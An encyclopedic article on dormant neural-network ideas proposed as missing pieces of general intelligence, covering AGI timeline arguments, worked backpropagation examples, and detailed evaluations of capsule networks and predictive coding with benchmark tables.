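# Dormant neural network ideas proposed as the missing pieces of general intelligence

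## What is claimed for dormant neural network ideas

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple numerical units, and they improve at a task by changing the strengths of the connections between units. Researchers have worked on them since at least the 1950s. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks of one particular design that companies train mostly on text. Researchers have also developed many other designs and training methods that never reached that scale. Some of these are dormant ideas, which still have advocates but are not a main component of the leading systems. Several well-known researchers hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need one of them. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ.

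Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), made a specific version of the claim in 2026. He said LLMs lack the ability to keep learning throughout their lives, because developers train them, release them, and leave them as they are. "Their weights never change," he said on the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, referring to the connection strengths that hold what a model has learned. He estimated that the skilful use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

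Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, told an audience in Seoul that a system that acts needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions". He thinks LLMs do not do this reliably, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He kept this view after 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun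 replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that AI still lacks fully autonomous driving, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

Other users of the site objected that the 17-year-old brings 17 years of training to the first lesson, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first objection is the more interesting one, because it moves the question back to how a child learns about space, motion and other people. LeCun and Sutton both place the gap about there. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also suspects that something may be missing. He sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" still need cracking, according to Transformer's survey of bets against the mainstream, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. According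 to the same survey, there is little hard evidence that scaling, which means making models better by making them bigger, will stop working soon.

### From a missing ingredient to a distant date

A popular line of argument turns the gap into a timeline, which is the field's word for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Today's methods lack an ingredient that general intelligence needs.
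2. The ingredient is among the old ideas that nobody has yet made work at scale.
3. Old ideas take decades to mature.

Therefore AGI is far off.

Few people defend the whole chain of argument in writing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a shorter version as a common objection to worries about AI: LLMs can never become AGI and the field needs a new paradigm, so AGI is too remote to worry about. He grants the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion, because he gives a 25% chance that an advance as large as the LLM, or as deep learning itself, will come within three to five years.

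The claim that the missing ingredient already exists fits poorly with the conclusion that general intelligence is still decades away. If someone published the right idea in 1990, only the engineering remains, and laboratories now have far more computing power for that than the idea's inventors did. If ideas take decades to mature, an old one has also already had some of that time. John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake and the founder of the AI company Keen, has similarly said that some work from the 1970s, 80s and 90s failed only for lack of scale and might be worth another look. He expects AGI around 2030, according to TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized*. Sutton says his own programme is "within reach".

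A person can accept that LLMs are missing something and still expect AGI soon, or still fear it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that he expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm, "brain-like AGI", rather than from scaling LLMs. This is why he disagrees with LLM-focused colleagues about how dangerous the transition will be. Arguing that AGI is far off because an ingredient is missing also requires evidence about how long particular old ideas have taken and what delayed them.

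### How a neural network learns

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Gradient descent reduces the loss by calculating how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, then moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

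Backpropagation is the standard way of finding those slopes. The smallest network that shows how it works has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and two weights. In this example, the input is x = 2, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, and the desired output is 3.

- Forward: the hidden neuron outputs h = w₁ × x = 1, and the network outputs y = w₂ × h = 2. With the loss set at half the squared error, it comes to ½ × (2 − 3)² = 0.5.
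- Backward, at the output: the error is y − 3 = −1. The slope for w₂ is this error times the signal that came through w₂, so −1 × h = −1.
- Backward, one layer down: the hidden neuron's share of the error is the output error times the weight that connects them, −1 × w₂ = −2. The slope for w₁ is that share times its own input, −2 × x = −4.
- Update: with a step size of 0.05, w₂ rises from 2 to 2.05 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.7.

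Run the network again and h = 1.4, y = 2.87, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.008.

Backpropagation is efficient because it reuses results. Once the hidden neuron's share of the error (−2) is known, it can be used to calculate the slope for every weight that feeds that neuron. A single backward sweep therefore yields the slopes for all the weights and takes about as much computation as a few forward sweeps. The naive alternative is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network to measure the effect. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, that would take 175 billion reruns per update. Several of the ideas listed below are alternatives to backpropagation, and any such alternative has to compete with this efficiency.

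An LLM is trained in the same way at enormous scale. It uses the transformer design, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Layers of "attention" then update each token's numbers with a weighted mixture of the numbers of the tokens before it. The network computes the weights separately for each text, so "bank" can have a different meaning beside "river" than beside "loan". Ordinary layers of neurons sit between the attention layers. The output is a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%.

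In two further rounds of training, people reward the answers they prefer, and then programs reward correct solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The second round is reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, and it accounts for much of the models' recent progress in reasoning. The magazine Transformer nonetheless attributes most of what the models know to the original text prediction.

### Why researchers doubt that the brain uses backpropagation

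Many advocates of older ideas start by observing that backpropagation is biologically implausible. Three objections to it recur, and the two-weight network illustrates each of them.

*Symmetric backward weights.* Backpropagation computed the hidden neuron's share of the error by multiplying by w₂, the strength of that neuron's outgoing connection. Synapses, the connections between real neurons, carry signals mainly in one direction. To run backpropagation, a brain would seem to need a second set of connections pointing backwards, with the same strengths as the forward set, and a way to keep the two sets equal as the forward strengths change.

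The computer ran forward and backward in separate phases. It kept x = 2 and h = 1 in memory from the forward phase and never mixed them with the backward numbers. Real neurons keep firing as new sights and sounds arrive, and nobody has found a mechanism in the cortex that halts perception while errors travel back.

*A global error signal.* The error of −1 comes from comparing the output with a supplied target of 3, and each weight in the network then needs its own exact share of that error. A synapse has access only to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps to a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many synapses at once. Sutton also doubts the targets. He told Sequoia Capital that no animal gets examples of how its muscles should twitch, because nobody could supply them.

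The objections count against backpropagation as a theory of the brain, but they do not show that a machine cannot reach general intelligence by that route. Sutton himself takes inspiration from animal learning but rejects it as a constraint. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on computer hardware. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, suspects that people may be better than machines only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

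The proponents' better evidence is that people can learn from far less experience than current AI systems. A teenager learns to drive in tens of hours, while the robotaxi company Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Waymo's cars are not LLMs, and the teenager also draws on years of earlier experience, but the difference is large enough to make it reasonable to look for a second learning algorithm that needs less experience.

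### The benchmarks and the stages of scaling

New ideas usually begin on image recognition, and three collections of labelled pictures come up again and again.

- MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. At 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, each comes to 3,072 numbers.
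- ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs. Researchers mostly use a subset of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, typically at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes some 150,000 numbers per image.

A good score on MNIST proves very little. A program that simply stores the training images and copies the label of the nearest match gets roughly 95 to 97% of the test digits right. CIFAR-10 is harder, though a student can train a good network on it in an afternoon. Many methods that look competitive on these two fall behind on ImageNet, and most of the arguments about dormant ideas concern what happens at that step. A four-stage scale makes the records comparable:

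- **Stage 0:** toy tasks.
- **Stage 1:** small benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.
- **Stage 2:** large benchmarks such as ImageNet, or models of a billion parameters (weights) or more.
- **Stage 3:** a working part of widely used systems.

The scale measures size and use, and merit only indirectly. An idea that reaches stage 3 as an altered component of someone else's method counts as absorbed, though its supporters may feel that mainstream researchers adopted the wrong part.

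The usual example of a revival is the convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights across an image so that the same detector works at every position. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten postcode digits. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a much larger one, AlexNet, on graphics processors and won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

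Those 23 years are the standard example for people who say that old ideas take decades to succeed. The core of the method hardly changed in that time. It was usefully refined, but the main differences were a million labelled photographs and hardware fast enough to process them. Other old ideas may also lack only data and hardware, or they may have defects that appear at scale, so each has to be judged separately.

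### The nine ideas and their champions

| Idea | What it changes | Champions |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Small groups of neurons represent an object's parts and their positions | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Predictive coding | Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from the mismatch | Rajesh Rao, Karl Friston, Rafal Bogacz |
| Active inference | Perception and action both serve to reduce surprise | Karl Friston |
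| Hebbian and other local learning rules | A connection changes according to signals at the two neurons it joins | Donald Hebb, who proposed the original rule in 1949; more recently Hinton |
| Spiking neural networks | Neurons exchange brief pulses in place of continuous numbers | Wolfgang Maass; Mike Davies at Intel |
| Neuroevolution | Random variation and selection design or train the network | Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune, Risto Miikkulainen |
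| Continual learning | The network goes on learning after release | Richard Sutton, Khurram Javed |
| Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) | The network predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, without the raw detail | Yann LeCun |
| Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems | Explicit rules and concepts work alongside learned weights | Gary Marcus, Yuan Cao |

Some of these ideas are much more dormant than others. Capsule networks are the closest to abandoned, since Hinton himself has moved on to other work. Predictive coding, active inference, local learning rules, spiking networks and neuroevolution all still have research communities, mostly in universities. Chip designers are also interested in spiking networks because they might save power.

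Companies are actively developing the last three ideas in the table. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. His co-founder is Javed, his former student. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and Cao's Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026. LeCun set out the JEPA architecture only in 2022, though parts of it go back to the 1990s.

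David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence by trial and error without any human data. The company is one of the best-funded bets against today's approach, but the table omits it because reinforcement learning is already a large part of LLM training and has not been dormant for some time.

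## Capsule networks

A capsule network is a neural network built from small groups of neurons called capsules. An ordinary neuron outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers, or vector, that represents how likely a particular thing is to be in an image and how it is placed, tilted, lit or stretched. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed the design in 2011. Hinton therefore already doubted convolutional networks a year before his AlexNet made them the standard tool for image recognition, and he kept returning to capsules for the next ten years.

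Capsule networks had a famous advocate in Geoffrey Hinton and, from 2017, Google's resources. If old ideas need only more data and better hardware to succeed, capsule networks should have had a good chance.

### The complaint about pooling

Each detector in a convolutional network produces one output for every position in the image. Many of these networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the largest output from each small patch of a detector's neighbouring outputs. As a result, a nose that moves by a pixel or two produces the same signal in the next layer. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts and saves computation, but after several rounds the network retains only the nose's rough position.

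Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang argued in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011) that pooling's tolerance to shifts in position was the wrong goal. Recognising whose face is in a picture depends on the exact spatial relation between nose and mouth, and pooling destroys that information. They wanted a capsule to output both the probability that the nose is present and the nose's pose (position, angle and size). As the nose moves, the probability should stay the same and the pose should change by exactly as much as the nose does.

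A capsule network uses poses to test whether parts form a whole. A nose capsule multiplies its pose by a learned matrix to predict the pose of the face it would belong to, and a mouth capsule does the same. If the two predictions match, the parts are arranged correctly and there is probably a face. The matrix relating a nose to its face is the same from every angle, so in principle the network has to learn it only once. An ordinary convolutional network needs more detectors or more training pictures to cover each new viewpoint.

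The 2011 experiments tested only the bottom layer of such a system. In the simplest, a network of 30 capsules received an MNIST digit and a shift of up to two pixels, and had to output the shifted digit. The capsules learned to output positions that moved by the right amount. Another experiment used 900 capsules and computer-drawn cars seen from many angles. Neither network classified images. Hinton and his colleagues acknowledged that a capsule can describe only one instance of its object at a time, so a nose capsule cannot correctly represent two noses close together.

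### Routing by agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, added the upper layers and trained the whole system to recognise digits. In their version a capsule's output is a single vector. Its length, always below 1, is the probability that the object is present, and its direction encodes the pose. Each lower capsule must then work out which upper capsule it belongs to. The procedure that settles this, routing by agreement, has five steps:

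1. *Prediction.* Lower capsule i multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The result, ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, is its prediction for the output of upper capsule j.
2. *Coupling.* Each pair of capsules has a score bᵢⱼ, which starts at zero. The coupling coefficient is cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), where k runs over all the upper capsules. The coefficients of any one lower capsule therefore add up to 1.
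3. *Sum.* Upper capsule j adds up its predictions, weighted by the coefficients: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
4. *Squash.* The upper capsule's output is vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|). This keeps the direction, shrinks short vectors almost to zero and brings long ones to just under 1.
5. *Agreement.* The product ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ is large when a prediction points the same way as the output. The procedure adds it to bᵢⱼ and returns to step 2.

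Sabour and colleagues ran three iterations. Backpropagation trains the matrices, while the network computes the coupling coefficients afresh for every image.

For example, suppose an image contains a loop above a line, and the two upper capsules represent the digits 9 and 6. The loop capsule outputs (0.8, 0), meaning an 80% chance that a loop is present. Its matrix for the 9 stretches this vector 2.5 times, to (2, 0). Its matrix for the 6 stretches it by the same amount and rotates it a quarter turn, giving (0, 2). If the line capsule predicts (2, 0) for the 9 and (0, −1) for the 6, the two capsules' predictions match for the 9 but point in opposite directions for the 6.

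- Coupling: every score is zero, so every coefficient is 0.5.
- Sum: the 9 gets 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 0). The 6 gets 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, −1) = (0, 0.5).
- Squash: the 9 has length 2, which becomes 4/5 = 0.8. The 6 has length 0.5, which becomes 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.
- Agreement: the loop's score rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the 9 and by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the 6. The line's score rises by 1.6 for the 9 and changes by −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 for the 6.
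- New coupling: the loop now sends 0.77 of its output to the 9 and 0.23 to the 6. The line sends 0.86 and 0.14.

On the next pass the 9 rises from 0.8 to 0.91 and the 6 falls from 0.2 to 0.09, although the image has not changed. Hinton hoped the strong links would form a parse tree, a diagram of which part belongs to which whole, like the diagram of a sentence's grammar.

### The results of 2017

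The network was small, with one convolutional layer feeding 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each. These fed ten capsules of 16 numbers, one per digit. The loss pushed the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the others below 0.1. A small extra network reconstructed the image from the correct capsule's 16 numbers, and its error was added to the loss, which encouraged the capsule to store the digit's pose.

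| Test | Capsule network's error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25% | 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters |
| MultiMNIST (two digits overlapping by about 80%) | 5.2% | 8.1% for a convolutional network with about twice as many parameters |
| affNIST (digits rotated, stretched or sheared, after training without such changes) | 21% | 34% for a convolutional network of similar size |
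| CIFAR-10 | 10.6%, with seven networks voting | No baseline of its own; about what convolutional networks managed when researchers first tried them on it |
| smallNORB (grey stereo photographs of toys) | 2.7% | On a par with the best published result |

Only the affNIST and overlapping-digit results support Hinton's argument, because they test unfamiliar poses and the sorting of parts into wholes. The MNIST gap is 14 images out of 10,000. The first bad sign was CIFAR-10, where the best convolutional networks of 2017 already had error rates below 4%. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the backgrounds, since a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in a picture, and real photographs contain too much clutter for that.

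In the paper's own experiments, routing made a clear difference only on overlapping digits, where it cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. A single iteration leaves the coefficients equal, so no routing takes place. On MNIST without the redrawing loss, the error was 0.34% with one iteration and 0.35% with three. With the redrawing loss, three iterations helped slightly, lowering the error from 0.29% to 0.25%.

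### EM routing, autoencoders and GLOM

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst revised the design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018). The vector had represented both the probability of presence and the pose. The new design used a single unit for the probability and a 4-by-4 matrix for the pose. Its routing used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for finding clusters. EM fits a bell curve to the predictions arriving at each upper capsule, reassigns each lower capsule according to how well its prediction fits, and repeats. An upper capsule switches on when the predictions it receives form a tight cluster.

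In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network without labels. The first stage found parts and their poses, and rebuilt the image from them. The second stage found a few whole objects that could explain where the parts were. Ordinary neural networks grouped the parts, replacing the earlier iterative routing. When the researchers sorted images by which object capsules were active, the groups matched the true classes for 98.7% of MNIST digits but only 55% of street-view house numbers. The next year Hinton's group applied capsules to 3D point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. Synced (2020) quoted his tweet about finding an object's natural parts without supervision: "If we start with point clouds, we can do it!"

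In 2021 Hinton proposed GLOM, which drops routing. A capsule network reserves a group of neurons for each kind of part and must decide which groups to connect. GLOM instead gives every image patch one vector for each level, from small part up to whole scene. Patches of the same nose should settle on nearly identical vectors at the nose level, partly through a simplified form of attention between patches. Each island of matching vectors then represents one node of the parse tree. Hinton published GLOM as a design without a working system, and Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues still described it as unimplemented in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023).

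### Does routing do anything?

The simplest way to test whether routing helps is to switch it off and leave everything else alone. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) did this for five published routing methods in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*. They put a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, and trained each version three times. The control versions used equal or random coupling coefficients. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

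| Routing method | Equal coefficients | 3 iterations | 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by agreement (2017) | 90.86 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| EM routing (2018) | 93.03 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| Optimisation-based variant | 93.39 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| Group-equivariant variant | 91.36 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| Attention-based variant | 93.20 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

Only the group-equivariant variant beat equal coefficients, and its 0.15-point lead was much smaller than the variation between its runs. More iterations generally lowered accuracy. Routing also failed to help with unfamiliar rotations, where it should have been strongest. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits at any angle. Routing by agreement scored 59.07% with three iterations and 61.68% with equal coefficients.

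A ResNet-34 may be powerful enough to recognise the object before the capsule layer, which would leave a single layer of capsules little to add. But routing also contributed little on single digits in the 2017 network, which had a much weaker front end.

Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, removed routing entirely. They replaced the matrices with element-by-element multiplication, left out the redrawing loss, and trained the network with backpropagation alone. Their best single network reached 99.83% on MNIST, up from 99.75% in 2017, with 5.5 times fewer parameters and a quarter of the training epochs (passes through the data). This comparison slightly overstates their gain. They rotated, squeezed, shifted and partly erased the training images, while Sabour and colleagues only shifted theirs by up to two pixels. Also, 99.83% was the best of many runs,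 whose averages lay between 99.74% and 99.77%. Their results suggest that routing is not needed to match the 2017 accuracy on MNIST.

### Starved capsules and missing parse trees

Mitterreiter and colleagues tested whether a parse tree forms at all. They trained 121 versions of the network on affNIST and CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. In their main example, which had five capsule layers, they counted how many different upper capsules each lower capsule sent its output to across all the images. This number should be high if the tree reflects the content of each image. In the middle layers it was below two, so the links were almost the same for every image. The lowest capsules were active for every image, so they did not represent parts that some images have and others lack. When the researchers rotated or shifted an image, the lengths of the capsule vectors changed, although they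 were supposed to stay constant.

They also found that many capsules died, meaning their output stayed near zero for every image. In the fourth layer of the example 63% were dead, and in some deeper networks more than 80% were. This happens because weak signals and small weights produce small slopes in backpropagation, as in the two-weight example earlier. If a capsule's output is close to zero, its matrices hardly change. If the matrices are small too, the capsule receives almost no error signal and its output stays near zero. The top layer avoids this because the loss acts on it directly.

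This limits depth, which gives modern networks much of their power. Mitterreiter and colleagues obtained a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six.

Their evidence only partly supports their claim that networks with equal coefficients do better than routed ones. On affNIST, equal coefficients do better in all 21 leading models they list, with the best pair at 92% against 88%. On CIFAR-10, routing matches or beats equal coefficients in every model they list. This suggests that the verdict "routing is useless" is too strong, though the starvation result does not depend on the comparison.

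### The cost of computing capsules

Every lower capsule needs its own matrix for every upper capsule, so the number of parameters grows rapidly with image size and the number of classes. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculated that the routing layer in the 2017 design needs 1.5 million parameters for MNIST and about 44 billion for ImageNet at the usual resolution. The ImageNet figure is a quarter of the size of GPT-3. They used a different front end, which reduces this number.

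Software made the problem worse. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) drew on their own attempts to do capsule research. According to Colyer's (2019) summary of the paper, published under the same title, convolutional capsules run reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on the accelerators, such as graphics chips, that researchers use for nearly all training. Engineers tune a small set of routines for these chips by hand, and capsule operations are not among them. Compilers that generate new routines automatically were not good enough. For an ordinary convolution, the code one of them produced after an hour's search was still eight times slower than the tuned version. The best option was to build capsules from existing routines, which copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary.

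In that work, according to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), the capsule model needed about four times fewer arithmetic operations and 16 times fewer parameters than a convolutional network, but it was significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. Some engineers have tried to solve this with special hardware. In *CapsAcc* (2018), Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique designed a chip for capsules because existing accelerators handled squashing and routing inefficiently. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes the network and simplifies the routing so that the model fits on reprogrammable chips.

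This is a good reason to think that capsules did not get a fair trial at large scale. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Paik and colleagues and Mitterreiter and colleagues found problems with capsules on small datasets, where speed was not the obstacle.

### What defenders can still say

Capsules have no formal definition, as Mitterreiter and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the 2017 network is an inadequate implementation of the capsule idea, which does not rule out the idea itself. They expect the many variants with the same kind of routing to have similar problems, but they did not test them all. Paik and colleagues also called for a better routing algorithm, and several researchers have proposed one. *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (2020), for example, replaced squashing with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers also use.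 Its networks still classified only small images, into at most 100 classes.

The highest ImageNet score that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find for any capsule network was 60.07%, from a 2019 variant with attention-based routing, which is about what AlexNet scored in 2012. The best transformer they cite scored 90.88%, and the best convolutional network scored 90.02%.

Capsules have survived in specialised uses, especially where data are scarce or exact shape matters. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) credits them with strong results in medical image analysis, often with fewer parameters than rival methods, and uses them to combine different types of mortgage data. *CapsBeam* (2025) uses a capsule network to form ultrasound images. *Investigation on deep learning-based galaxy image translation models* (2025) applies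 one to telescope images, with separate capsule outputs for spiral and elliptical galaxies. That network has about 6.4 million parameters, fewer than the original digit-reading capsule network. In April 2026, *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) was still building capsule networks into a new method.

A more ambitious defence is that capsules succeeded under another name, as the attention mechanism in transformers. Sabour and colleagues described routing as "a parallel attention mechanism", and both methods pass vectors between layers, compare them by multiplication, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. In routing, each lower capsule divides its output among the upper capsules, so an upper capsule can end up with almost nothing, whereas in attention each receiving token divides its weights among the tokens it draws on, so every token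 receives a full share. Mitterreiter and colleagues credit this difference with sparing attention from the starvation problem.

Attention also needs far fewer matrix entries, because it uses the same few matrices for every pair of vectors, while routing needs a separate one for each pair. With 1,000 vectors of 16 numbers on each side, routing needs 256 million entries and a basic attention layer needs under a thousand. The transformer appeared a few months before the 2017 capsule paper, so its attention did not come from capsules, and transformers are not designed to build a parse tree. Explicit poses and a tree of parts, which were Hinton's own part of the idea, are missing from today's leading systems.

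Capsule networks reached stage 1. The 2019 variant tested on ImageNet barely reached stage 2, with a score about seven years behind the best models.

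## Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. Its best-known form comes from a 1999 *Nature Neuroscience* paper by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard about the visual cortex. In their model, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level passes up only the error, the part of its activity that the prediction missed. They trained a small network on photographs of natural scenes. Its error neurons behaved like certain real cells, which respond to a short bar but almost stop responding when the bar extends past the small area of the image they cover. Rao and Ballard argued that long edges are common in nature, so the upper level predicts them well and little error remains.

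In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz adapted predictive coding to train neural networks. *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) describes how they reversed the direction of prediction so that the network predicts a label from an image. The resulting weight changes were close to those of backpropagation, although each connection used only signals available at its two ends.

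The case for predictive coding as a basis for general AI is mostly indirect. Karl Friston made it part of a larger theory, the free energy principle, in which perception, learning and action all serve to reduce surprise. VERSES AI, a company built around that theory, has funded Tommaso Salvatori, one of the main researchers on predictive coding as a training method. Researchers who try to scale the method usually claim less than Friston does. They argue that the brain cannot run backpropagation, that it may run something like predictive coding, and that machines that learn this way might use less energy or forget less. The link to general intelligence is that the human cortex is the only known example of it, so the cortex's learning rule is worth studying, though other rules might also work.

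### Settling before learning

A predictive coding network has the same layers and weights as an ordinary one. During training, however, the activity of a hidden layer can differ from what the previous layer would produce. Write hₗ for the activity of layer l, Wₗ for the weights feeding it, and f for the simple function each neuron applies. The layer's error is its activity minus the prediction from the layer before, and the energy of the network is half the sum of all the squared errors:

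E = ½ Σₗ |eₗ|², where eₗ = hₗ − f(Wₗhₗ₋₁)

Training on one example has three steps:

1. *Start.* Fix the input layer to the image and run an ordinary forward pass. Every hidden error is now zero. Then fix the output layer to the correct label, which puts all the error at the output.
2. *Inference phase.* Hold the weights still and move the hidden activities in small steps that lower the energy. Each layer needs only its own error and that of the next layer. The phase ends when the activities settle.
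3. *Learning phase.* Hold the activities still and change each weight in proportion to the error at the neuron it feeds, times the activity of the neuron it comes from.

A trained network does not need to settle, because without a fixed label a single forward pass makes every error zero. It therefore runs exactly like a network trained by backpropagation, as *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out.

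The two-weight network used earlier to explain backpropagation shows how training differs. With an input of 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, it outputs 2, but the desired output is 3. Backpropagation leaves the hidden activity h at 1 and works out how to change the weights. Predictive coding fixes the output at 3 and adjusts h to minimize the energy, ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − 2h)². The first term pulls h towards 1, the value predicted from the input, and the second pulls it towards 1.5, the value that would give the right output. The minimum is at h = 1.4, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the hidden neuron and 0.2 at the output.

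The change to w₁ is then proportional to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the change to w₂ is proportional to 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, compared with 4 and 1 under backpropagation.

| Method | Step size | New w₁ | New w₂ | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.05 | 0.008 |
| Predictive coding | 0.05 | 0.54 | 2.01 | 0.340 |
| Predictive coding | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2.07 | 0.005 |

Predictive coding makes almost the same change as backpropagation when its step is five times larger. The factor is five because, in a network like this one, with one hidden layer and no f, the settled energy equals the ordinary loss divided by 1 plus the squared size of the output weights, according to *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026). Here the divisor is 1 + 2² = 5, which matches the settled energy of 0.1, a fifth of the original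 loss of 0.5.

Predictive coding therefore removes the need to send an exact error to every weight from far away, but the other biological objections remain. The output error still reaches h multiplied by w₂, so the backward connection must match the forward one, and the weights cannot change until the activities settle. Incremental predictive coding, a variant, avoids this delay by updating the weights at every settling step.

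### The cost of settling

In the example, settling steps of size 0.1 take h from 1 to 1.2, 1.3, 1.35 and 1.375, halving the remaining gap each time. Each step requires about as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward and backward pass, although in principle all the layers can update at once. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast software library for the method and times it against backpropagation. On a small fully connected network, predictive coding took 1.94 seconds per pass through the data and backpropagation took 1.82. On a seven-layer convolutional network, predictive coding took 54.6 seconds and backpropagation took 7.6.

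Deeper networks also need more settling. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) showed in *μPC* that adding layers turns the energy into a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor. Steps must be small to avoid bouncing off the sides, so progress along the floor is very slow. The deepest networks in the 2026 paper on width and depth needed up to 100,000 settling steps to converge. Networks can often learn with far fewer steps, roughly one per layer, which would make predictive coding about as fast as backpropagation on a graphics chip, but the activities don't finish settling in that many steps.

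### Accuracy fell as networks got deeper

Pinchetti and colleagues also ran the most thorough comparison of accuracy, testing several versions of predictive coding on the same networks and tuning each one. The table shows each method's best accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The VGG networks are plain convolutional networks with the stated number of layers, and ResNet-18 has 18 layers with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

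| Network | Best predictive coding | Best backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| VGG-7 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| VGG-9 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.4 | 93.2 |

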